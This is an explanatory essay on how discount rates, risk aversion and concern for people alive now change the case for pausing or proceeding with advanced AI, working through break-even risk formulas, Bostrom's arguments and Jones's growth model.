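# How discounting, risk aversion and concern for living people change the choice between pausing and proceeding with AI

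## The choice between pausing and proceeding, and the values it depends on

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that can do nearly all intellectual work better than people. Such systems might speed up medical progress and make the world far richer, but they might also kill everyone. Governments and companies can respond with a pause, meaning any deliberate delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, or they can proceed without one.

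Much of the public argument is about the catastrophe probability, the chance that developing or deploying advanced AI kills everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected some well-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%.

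People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to pause. Suppose Ana and Ben both put it at 10%. Ana thinks life is already good and that a world where AI succeeds would be about 5% better than a world without it. Ben thinks success would cure most of the diseases that would otherwise kill him and everyone he knows, and he values that world at twice the one without AI. Ana wants to pause and Ben wants to proceed. Both are consistent, because Ben expects to gain much more from the same risk.

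### The break-even risk

Write V0 for the value of the world without advanced AI, V1 for the value of a world where AI succeeds, and p for the catastrophe probability. Count a catastrophe as worth zero. Proceeding yields V1 with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V1. Proceeding is better when

(1 − p) × V1 > V0

or, after dividing by V1 and rearranging, when

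p < 1 − V0/V1.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the catastrophe probability at which pausing and proceeding are equally good. For Ana, V1 is 1.05 times V0, so her break-even risk is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. For Ben, V1 is twice V0, so his break-even risk is 50%. Their shared estimate of 10% lies between the two. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should proceed only if success would make the world at least 11% better, because 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

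The formula contains two values and no forecast of catastrophe, though people easily confuse values with forecasts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, once wrote that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter". In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recounts that some readers took it for his estimate of the danger from AI. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which he also put at around 2%. A discovery about how safe AI systems are should change that estimate, but it gives him no reason to change his Faust parameter.

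The formula gives a catastrophe a value of zero, which is natural if it kills everyone, but some disasters would leave survivors. If a disaster has value D, the break-even risk becomes (V1 − V0)/(V1 − D). With V0 at 100, V1 at 200 and D at 50, Ben's break-even risk rises from 50% to 67%.

V0 is harder to estimate. After a permanent halt, it is the value of a world that never gets advanced AI. After a temporary pause, it also includes the chance of getting AI later and more safely, which raises V0 and lowers the break-even risk. Some people doubt that a pause would be temporary. The pseudonymous blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment would collapse and be hard to restart, and that never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who believes this would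 assign V0 a low value, and could favour proceeding without thinking AI is safe.

### Discounting the future

Many of AI's benefits would arrive decades from now, so V0 and V1 depend on how much a later benefit counts today. Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a yearly rate ρ (rho), a benefit t years away counts for 1/(1 + ρ)^t of its full value. A benefit 50 years away keeps 61% of its value at a rate of 1% and 23% at 3%. After 200 years, those shares fall to 14% and about 0.3%.

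Official discount rates are usually higher than this because they include more than pure time preference. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the British government's standard rate as 3.5% a year, of which only 0.5 points are pure time preference. Another 1 point allows for unpredictable risks such as natural disasters. The remaining 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future and will benefit less from an extra pound. HM Treasury leaves out those 2 points when it discounts health, on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. This difference matters here because AI might bring both wealth and longer lives.

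A person who prefers a treat this year because they might die before the next one is being prudent, which involves no pure time preference. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explains that a model which already includes deaths should leave them out of the discount rate, or it will count them twice.

The research centre CETEx argues that ρ should be zero, because any positive rate favours present generations over future ones. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, treat 0 and 0.5% as the plausible values and recommend keeping 0.5%. Bostrom calls 3%, six times that figure, a medium rate. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the British figures are for public projects and he is discounting years in the lives of people who already exist. Someone who is impatient about their own old age doesn't disadvantage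 another generation. But 3% is still a substantial assumption, and anyone who uses it should explain why.

### Three things called risk aversion

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. The standard way to write this uses one number, γ (gamma), for how fast the value falls. If c is a person's yearly consumption, their welfare in that year is

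u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person with this function feels the same about a gamble over, say, a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. When their consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive compared with death, which has a utility of zero. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) bases ū on a common American valuation of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. Jones calls this ratio the value of a year of life. With today's consumption set to 1, a ratio of six makes the utility of consumption c equal to 6 + log c for log utility and 7 − 1/c for γ = 2.

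| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Welfare with log utility | Welfare with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.82 | just under 7 |

The log curve gets flatter but never stops rising. The curve for γ = 2 quickly levels off just below a ceiling of 7, so it is an example of bounded utility. With γ = 2, people who are ten times as rich as today have gained nine-tenths of the extra welfare that wealth could ever bring them.

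This is enough to make people disagree about a pause. Suppose AI would double everyone's consumption for good and change nothing else, while consumption without AI would stay where it is. With log utility the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.69, or 10.4%. With γ = 2 it is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. Two people who agree on a 10% catastrophe probability, and agree on exactly what AI would deliver, end up on opposite sides. (Larger gains pull the two further apart, which is why Jones's results depend so heavily on γ.)

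The evidence doesn't settle which of the two columns is right. HM Treasury uses a value of 1 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, at which an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income. Welfare still has a ceiling at 1.25, but with Jones's calibration the ceiling is 10 instead of 7, so there is a good deal more to gain from getting rich.

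The curve can also apply to years of life. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. The bet leaves their expected years unchanged, so people who refuse it must value the added years less than the ones they already expect. Bostrom counts in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which weight each year of life by how good it is, so ten years at half of normal quality make five QALYs. He values a person's total QALYs, x, with the same kind of function, x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and takes γ = 0.26 from studies of how people choose between health outcomes. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its value by 1.67, and a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for it, compared with 50% if every year counted equally.

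This γ is not comparable with the γ for consumption, because someone can place little value on extra consumption but a great deal on extra years of life. It must also be below 1. At 1 or above, zero years of life has a value of minus infinity, so no gain could justify any chance of immediate death.

Finally, some people are especially averse to everyone dying together. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has joined an advisory panel for AI safety work, describes a colleague's argument for doing such work. The colleague argues that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation, like Jones's models, treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of eight million people. Each individual faces the same risk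 of death from a 10% chance of extinction as from the certain death of a random 10% of the population, but Jones concedes that many people would not regard the two as equivalent. Giving extinction extra weight lowers the break-even risk, and neither version of γ captures that weight.

Bostrom notes that one could read the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. This reading doesn't work for someone with a special aversion to extinction, because it gives the same score to a catastrophe that is certain to kill a tenth of the population and a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

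### Whose lives count, and for how long

The reason for this special aversion is often that extinction would also prevent all later generations. In that case, the aversion belongs to the separate question of whose welfare to include in V0 and V1. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here taken to be those alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including people who will exist only if humanity survives.

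Suppose AI would raise the value of living people's remaining lives from 1 to 2. If only they count, the break-even risk is 50%. If future generations also count, and their lives would be worth 98 with or without AI, the total value is 99 without AI and 100 with it, so the break-even risk drops to 1%. But if AI would double the value of future generations' lives too, the total with AI is again twice the total without it, and the break-even risk returns to 50%. The impersonal view therefore favours caution only to the extent that humanity could have a good long future without advanced AI, or could get it later.

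For people alive now, the most important number is the mortality rate, the yearly chance that a person dies of causes other than an AI catastrophe. At a constant rate m, people live another 1/m years on average, which is 50 years at 2% and 100 years at 1%. In rich countries the rate for people aged 20 to 25 is only 0.05% to 0.08%. Bostrom calculates that someone whose rate stayed in that range for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

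Pure time preference, which gives later years less weight, reduces such gains. With an annual mortality rate m and a rate of time preference ρ, the value of a remaining life is 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. Suppose AI would cut the mortality rate from 2% to 1%. With no discounting, remaining life rises from 50 years to 100, and the break-even risk is 50%. At ρ = 3%, the value of remaining life rises from the equivalent of 20 undiscounted years to 25, and the break-even risk is 20%.

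The formula for the break-even risk assumes a one-off risk at launch. Other models have a yearly risk that continues for as long as the AI is in use. With a yearly rate h, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−hT). A rate of 1% gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over ten years, close to Hubinger's figure for the next decade, and a 63% chance over a century. People can also stop running a yearly risk partway through, which they cannot do with a risk they ran in full at launch.

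A yearly risk of extinction reduces the expected value of future benefits in the same way as a higher mortality rate or a higher ρ. At 1% a year, it cuts the expected value of a benefit 50 years away to about 61%. The risk is easy to count twice, because discount rates may already include it. According to Freeman and Groom, the current British rate includes 1 percentage point for unpredictable risks, which covers existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. An analyst who used the full 3.5% rate and then subtracted the danger from AI separately would count some of the same deaths again.

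## Bostrom's 2003 argument: safety for future generations, speed for the living

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed speed against safety in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), more than twenty years before his paper on the timing of superintelligence. He asks what humanity loses by developing advanced technology late, and concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should put safety far ahead of speed, while one who counts only people alive now has strong reasons to want both. The 2003 paper is about technology in general, and the settlement of space in particular, but its argument also applies to AI.

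### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom starts from the observation that the energy of stars is going to waste because nobody is there to use it. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10^13 stars. Computers around a single star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second. Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for people with ordinary bodies. If ten billion of them lived around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

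A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the total welfare in them, should put avoiding extinction ahead of hurrying, even though the reason to hurry can seem overwhelming. Delay loses only a small part of the very long future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom calls the larger danger existential risk, the chance of an outcome that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. This is broader than the catastrophe probability, because humanity could survive with its prospects ruined. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

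Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last 1 billion years and be equally good throughout, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. A ten-year pause gives up one hundred-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

Using the figure for ordinary bodies, the ten-year pause loses 10^22 lives and the one-point reduction saves 10^28. The population size doesn't affect the exchange rate, because the number of people per century multiplies both the loss and the gain. Eight billion people living on Earth for a billion years, rather than a populated supercluster, would still give a rate of 10 million years of delay per percentage point. The rate depends on how long the future lasts and how much its later parts count.

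Bostrom assumes no pure time preference, though he thinks his view of the loss from delay could accommodate some. But even a small rate greatly shortens the delay that a reduction in risk can justify. At a yearly rate ρ, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01/ρ years, which is two years at the British Treasury's 0.5% and four months at 3%.

A continuing risk of extinction has the same effect. If humanity survived the arrival of AI and then faced a 10% chance of extinction in every later century, it could expect to last about another thousand years, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* argues more generally that, across a range of assumptions, high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable. Bostrom's exchange rate therefore depends on humanity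 becoming very safe at some point after the dangerous period.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives a reason to expect this. A well-built superintelligence would almost eliminate natural risks such as asteroids and make accidents and wars less likely, which also seems to favor building it soon. Bostrom agrees that it should preferably come before other dangerous technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, since superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the danger from superintelligence. But he also expects superintelligence to become less risky to create over several decades, as researchers learn how to control it, and he treats that as an important reason to prefer a later date if future generations count.

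### Why people alive now might want speed

In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it harms people who already exist. He first supposes that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive at the time. He judges this loss roughly comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but not automatically the top priority.

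He then considers the possibility that medicine will learn to stop or reverse ageing, and that some people alive today will therefore survive to share in that future. He argues that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%, because technological forecasts have such a poor record.

Even a 1% chance of a much longer life can matter a great deal. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that people who stopped ageing but still died at the rate of Americans aged 30 to 31 (0.13% a year) would live for about 770 years on average. Suppose someone has 40 years left, and successful AI would give them a 1% chance of 770 years instead and change nothing else. Their life expectancy rises from 40 years to 47, and their break-even risk is 15%. With pure time preference of 3%, the break-even risk falls to less than 1%, because most of the added years are far in the future.

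Bostrom considers a much larger gain, perhaps billions of years of subjective experience with greatly expanded abilities. If every year counts equally, a 1% chance of that outweighs almost any risk of dying now. He recognises that this depends on extra years keeping their value. He observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people with far less money, but he sees no clear reason why longer life and greater mental powers must face the same limit. The philosopher Larry Temkin is less sure, and says that his favourite rock music no longer gives him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he try some new music. Someone with bounded utility over years of life has a better answer to Bostrom, since a 1% chance of those extra years is then worth at most 1% of the maximum utility, however many years are on offer.

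People alive now can benefit from a large prize only if humanity survives and they are still alive when it arrives. Suppose that 1% of living people die each year, that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and that success would bring lives so long that the years spent waiting hardly matter. Proceeding gives living people a 90% chance of a long life. After a one-year pause, only 99% of them are still alive, so the pause helps them only if it cuts the risk to below 9.1%. A ten-year pause would have to cut it to below 0.5%. A pause of 11 years couldn't help them even if it removed the risk, because more than 10% of them would have died by then.

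In this example, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth roughly one year of delay, compared with 10 million years for a utilitarian who counts future people as well as living ones.

Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and should emphasise speed. He makes the case more firmly in *Superintelligence*, where he argues that almost everyone now alive will by default be dead within a century, and that a successful superintelligence could almost certainly extend the remaining people's lives indefinitely. Any added existential risk, he writes, is "probably outweighed" by the better chance of living to see superintelligence. He therefore thinks faster progress in computer hardware is desirable on the person-affecting view and, tentatively, undesirable on the impersonal one. His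 2026 paper examines only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

### When concern for the living favours caution

The case for speed depends on AI greatly extending people's lives. If someone with 40 years left puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, AI would have to add at least 4.4 years to their life before they should accept the risk, assuming it didn't improve their quality of life. Cures for a few common cancers might not add that much. In 2026, Bostrom calculated a break-even risk of 97% by assuming that success would raise remaining life from 40 years to 1,400.

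The treatment also has to arrive in time for people alive today. If AI discovered how to stop ageing but the treatment took 80 years to develop and test, few of today's adults would benefit, however early the AI arrived. AI must also be the only likely source of the treatment, or at least by far the fastest. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that people with a person-affecting view should fear extinction again as soon as society has a modest chance of greatly extending life. If AI would certainly give people 1,000 years instead of 40, their break-even risk would be 96%. If they already had an even chance of those 1,000 years without AI, it would be 48%, because they would have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

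The case for speed also depends on waiting doing little to make AI safer. A one-year pause that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be well worth it for living people, even if AI could give them very long lives. In the example above, they would gain about as much from it as they would lose from four more years of ordinary deaths. The person-affecting view does not itself determine how much a year of research would reduce the risk.

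Even without any life extension, living people have a lot to lose from extinction. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) used a world population of 7.6 billion, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and supposed that spending $1 billion in a given year would reduce that year's risk by a hundredth of its size. Multiplying these central figures gives about 247,000 years of life saved, at about $4,000 per year of life. Lewis's own estimate, which accounts for uncertainty in the inputs, has a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

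That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much extra healthcare spending in rich countries. The estimate rests on a rough guess about how much spending reduces the risk, as Lewis acknowledges. If the risk were 10% and the same spending cut it by the same proportion, each year of life would cost a tenth as much.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case using the methods American agencies use to judge road safety. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount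 the total at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit still comes to $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans who were alive in 2025.

Discounting weakens this argument much less than it weakened Bostrom's exchange rate, because the deaths in question would happen within a decade. Concern for living people can therefore justify large spending on safety even at a high discount rate, but it does not necessarily justify a pause. The AI part of the programme consists of safety research and governance work, which need not delay new medicines. Shulman and Thornley do count very cautious regulation of technology as a burden on present citizens, who might miss cures for diseases.

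### Should only existing people count?

Lewis notes that many people see great value in making people happy but little or none in creating happy people. Nobody is worse off for never having been born. Leaving potential people out of the calculation also avoids some extreme demands. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government which treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to require huge sacrifices of its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that most of them would stop supporting it.

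But counting only people who exist today has strange results. Lewis mentions a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. On this view, planting it harms nobody who counts. A pause raises the same problem on a shorter timescale, because children will be born during it and a catastrophe at launch would kill them too. It's hard to see why a one-day-old baby should count in the decision while a child born next year should not.

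The person-affecting perspective would still cover hardly any future people if it included everyone who will exist whatever we decide, which is how Bostrom defines it in *Superintelligence*. A pause would change people's jobs, whom they meet and when they conceive children. Different sperm would fertilise different eggs, producing different people. Before long, almost every new child would be someone who wouldn't have existed without the pause.

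This is the non-identity problem, which philosophers associate mainly with Derek Parfit. Suppose one policy would give the next century's people short but worthwhile lives, and another would lead to different people with longer lives. Nobody born under the first policy could complain that they would have been better off under the second, because they would never have existed. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the first policy is no worse than the second, which most people find very hard to believe.

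Bostrom accepts the implication in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*, writing that on the person-affecting view, our influence over which people will exist gives us no general moral reason to act. A less drastic reply is to stop tracking particular individuals and count whoever is born in 2035, as a town planner provides schools for children without knowing who they will be. This reply addresses both the bomb and children born during a pause.

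It also weakens the argument for speed. If 1% of people die during a year's pause and at least as many are born, the number who live to receive the long lives AI makes possible doesn't fall. They are different people, but that doesn't matter on a view that ignores identity. Most of the loss from waiting then disappears, leaving only the year in which everyone goes without the benefits of AI.

A defender of speed can reply that a new baby doesn't make up for the death of a grandmother, and most people would agree. But the defender can hold that view and still count the baby's interests when deciding how safe the launch should be. Counting people born during a pause changes little if the pause is short. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the world averted a global catastrophe in 2035, Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved in their country. Leaving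 out people born after 2025 would therefore ignore about a fifth of the years of life at stake after ten years, and much more after fifty.

Some philosophers reject the assumption that existence can't benefit anyone. According to Gustafsson and Kosonen, Parfit and John Broome argue that it can't be better for a person to exist than not to exist, while Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that it can. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, someone can hold that outcomes matter only through their effects on people and still count the happy lives that extinction would prevent.

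Extinction might also be bad for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the view that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now has value for them partly because others will carry it on. Even if only living people count, Scheffler's point gives them a reason for caution that is left out when we count only their remaining years.

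Many people will want to give extra weight to those alive now without ignoring everyone else. Bostrom says only that such mixed views might or might not favour speed, but it is difficult for them to do so on his own numbers. If a ten-year pause cuts the risk from 10% to 9%, and 1% of people die each year, about 600 million fewer of today's eight billion people would reach the long lives that AI offers. The lower risk would also save 10^28 future lives on Bostrom's lower estimate. Even if each lost long life mattered as much as a thousand ordinary ones, a mixed view would favour the pause if it gave future lives just one part in 10^16 of their normal weight. Anyone who holds a mixed view and still wants speed has to discount the future, expect it to be much shorter, or refuse to let tiny weights on enormous numbers decide the matter.

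## Jones's first growth model: how risk aversion changes the answer

In Bostrom's 2003 argument, the reward for speed is more people or longer lives. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asks how much risk would be worth taking just to make people richer. He circulated his paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones has since joined Anthropic, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow faster but might kill everyone. The model leaves out medicine.

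### The stopping rule

A planner chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, each person's consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly risk δ (delta) that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner then switches the AI off, which ends both the growth and the risk, and any survivors consume c forever. To simplify the algebra, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once.

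If N people each enjoy utility u(c) every year, and the planner discounts at a rate ρ, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

Running the AI a little longer raises each person's yearly utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also adds a risk δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop when

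u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is v(c), the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The right-hand side is the growth AI delivers per unit of risk.

For the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, v is about 6. Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. The first year of AI then carries a 1% risk of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the AI is worth starting. As people get richer, v rises, and so does the expected loss from each further year. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain and the planner should stop.

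### From 40 years to four and a half

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, where today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, so consumption has risen 55-fold. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the steps are as follows.

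- An extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c) = 1/c², so c × u′(c) = 1/c.
- Dividing 7 − 1/c by 1/c gives v(c) = 7c − 1, which is 6 today.
- The planner stops when 7c − 1 = 10. Consumption is then 11/7, or 1.57 times today's.
- At 10% growth this takes log(1.57)/0.1, or 4.5 years. The chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, while a planner with γ = 2 stops after consumption rises 57%. They differ because of how quickly v, the value of life relative to consumption, rises as consumption grows. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, but with log utility, consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v by four points.

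Jones gives results for γ of 1, 2 and 3. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5 come from the same formula. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 to the British government.

| γ | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

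Most of the drop happens between 1 and 1.5, a range in which economists disagree about γ all the time.

The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a modest gain. Expected utility per year is 6 without AI and 6.70 with 40 years of it. Stopping after 20 years gives 6.55, which keeps more than three-quarters of the gain and lowers the chance of extinction from 33% to 18%.

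Underestimating γ also does more harm than overestimating it. If the log curve is right but the planner stops after 4.5 years, expected utility is 8% below its best level. If γ is really 2 but the planner runs the AI for 40 years, expected utility is 23% below its best level, and much lower than if nobody had ever switched the AI on. A planner who is unsure about γ and gives the two curves equal weight should stop much sooner than under log utility, after about ten years, and accept a risk of about 10%.

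### The inputs other than γ

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life is already 6, so the planner should never start. This holds for every γ in Jones's table, because he sets each curve to give a value of 6 today, and γ only affects how fast that value rises afterwards. The planner should start only if δ is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Even below that threshold, raising δ from 1% to 1.5% cuts the best period of use from 40 years to about seven with log utility.

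Two people with the same γ can therefore disagree completely because one thinks AI is slightly more dangerous than the other does. Jones calls both of his values for δ "completely made up", and nobody can measure a yearly risk of extinction to within half a percentage point.

Making AI safer can increase the total risk the planner accepts, because the planner then uses the AI for longer. If the annual extinction risk δ falls from 1% to 0.5%, a planner with log utility should run the AI for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the period of use rises to 11 years and the total risk to about 5%. The planner is still better off in both cases.

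The 10% growth rate is deliberately generous, at five times the American average of the last 150 years. Jones's more recent simulations, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give growth of only 2% to 3% if AI continues past patterns of automation, and 4.7% to 13% if the rapid progress of computer chips spreads to every task. With 3% growth, the AI would be worth starting only if δ were below 0.5%, and with 13% growth the limit would be about 2.2%.

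The estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption is also uncertain, because it depends on Jones's $10 million valuation of a life. Economists base such valuations largely on the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. *The Value of Statistical Life*, which combines six meta-analyses, gives a central value of $7 million and a range of $2.4 million to $11.2 million. With Jones's other figures unchanged, $7 million makes a year of life worth 4.4 years of consumption. A planner with log utility should then use the AI for about six years even at δ = 2%, accepting a 12% risk of extinction. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the US Department of Transportation's latest figure of $13.7 million. That raises the multiple to 8.6, and at δ = 1% the planner should use the AI for 14 years instead of 40. The conclusion that the planner should stop at once at δ =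 2% is therefore much less firm than it looks in the table.

### Why population and the discount rate cancel out

The stopping rule doesn't depend on the population N or the discount rate ρ, because the gain from another year of AI and the loss from another year of risk both contain the factor N/ρ, which cancels. Doubling the population doubles both the number of people who get richer and the number who might die. A planner who cares less about the future gives less weight to future wealth and future deaths, in the same proportion.

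Someone who counts only living people should therefore run the AI for as long as someone who counts every later generation. This is surprising after Bostrom's 2003 argument, in which counting future people raised the acceptable delay from about one year to 10 million years. The two answers match here because, in Jones's model, AI improves every future year by the same proportion, and nobody ever gets richer without it.

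That is a strong assumption, because ordinary growth at the usual 2% a year would produce the same 55-fold rise in about 200 years. People born after that would gain little from AI's earlier growth but would lose everything in an extinction, so giving them more weight should make the planner more cautious. Houlden (2024), an essay extending *The AI Dilemma*, adds 2% growth outside the period of AI use and lets the risk arrive year by year. For a planner whose utility is very close to logarithmic, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. In one other case, the added growth removes the reason to use AI. Jones's second model, which compares whole futures with and without AI, also includes ordinary growth, and the discount rate matters in that model.

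### Why poorer people accept more risk

The figure of six is for the average American. It varies widely between people because, in the model, life is worth more years of consumption to those who consume more. The table shows the formula's results for people at different levels of consumption, with growth of 10%.

| Consumption per year | Value of a year of life, log utility | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Highest δ worth accepting, log utility | Highest δ worth accepting, γ = 2 |
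|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 69.0 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

With log utility, a 10% rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility for everyone, so rich people are more cautious only because they have better lives to lose. With γ = 2, the same rise also adds less utility for rich people than for poor people, and the difference in caution between them becomes very large. Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, that poorer countries may therefore be more willing than the United States to take risks with AI. This assumes that they would share in the growth. If the profits stayed in California, people in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction but gain very little.

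In the same article, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. But in his model, their wealth should make them more careful. Even with log utility, anyone who consumes more than about $2.2 million a year should refuse to start at δ = 1%. A billionaire who wants to proceed must have a lower γ, expect faster growth or less danger, or want something other than consumption, such as a place in history.

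The curve for γ = 2 gives absurd results for very poor people. Utility is 7 − 1/c, which is zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and negative below that. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so the curve implies that most people there would be better off dead. It may still describe how Americans feel about getting richer, but we can't use it to estimate how much risk the world's poor would accept.

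### What the evidence supports

One way to estimate γ is to look at how wages affect how much people work. When a worker's wage rises by 1%, each hour earns 1% more, but the worker is also about 1% richer, which makes each dollar worth γ% less. If γ is well above 1, people should cut their hours sharply when wages rise. In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) used 33 sets of estimates of how wages and other income affect work, and found that they implied an average γ of 0.71. Allowing for the possibility that people value consumption more when they work raised the average to 0.97. For γ to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce work by more than any of the studies had found.

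People behave quite differently with investments and insurance, where they often pay a lot to avoid modest losses. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, it finds an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. It also finds that economists typically choose a higher γ for their models than the estimates support.

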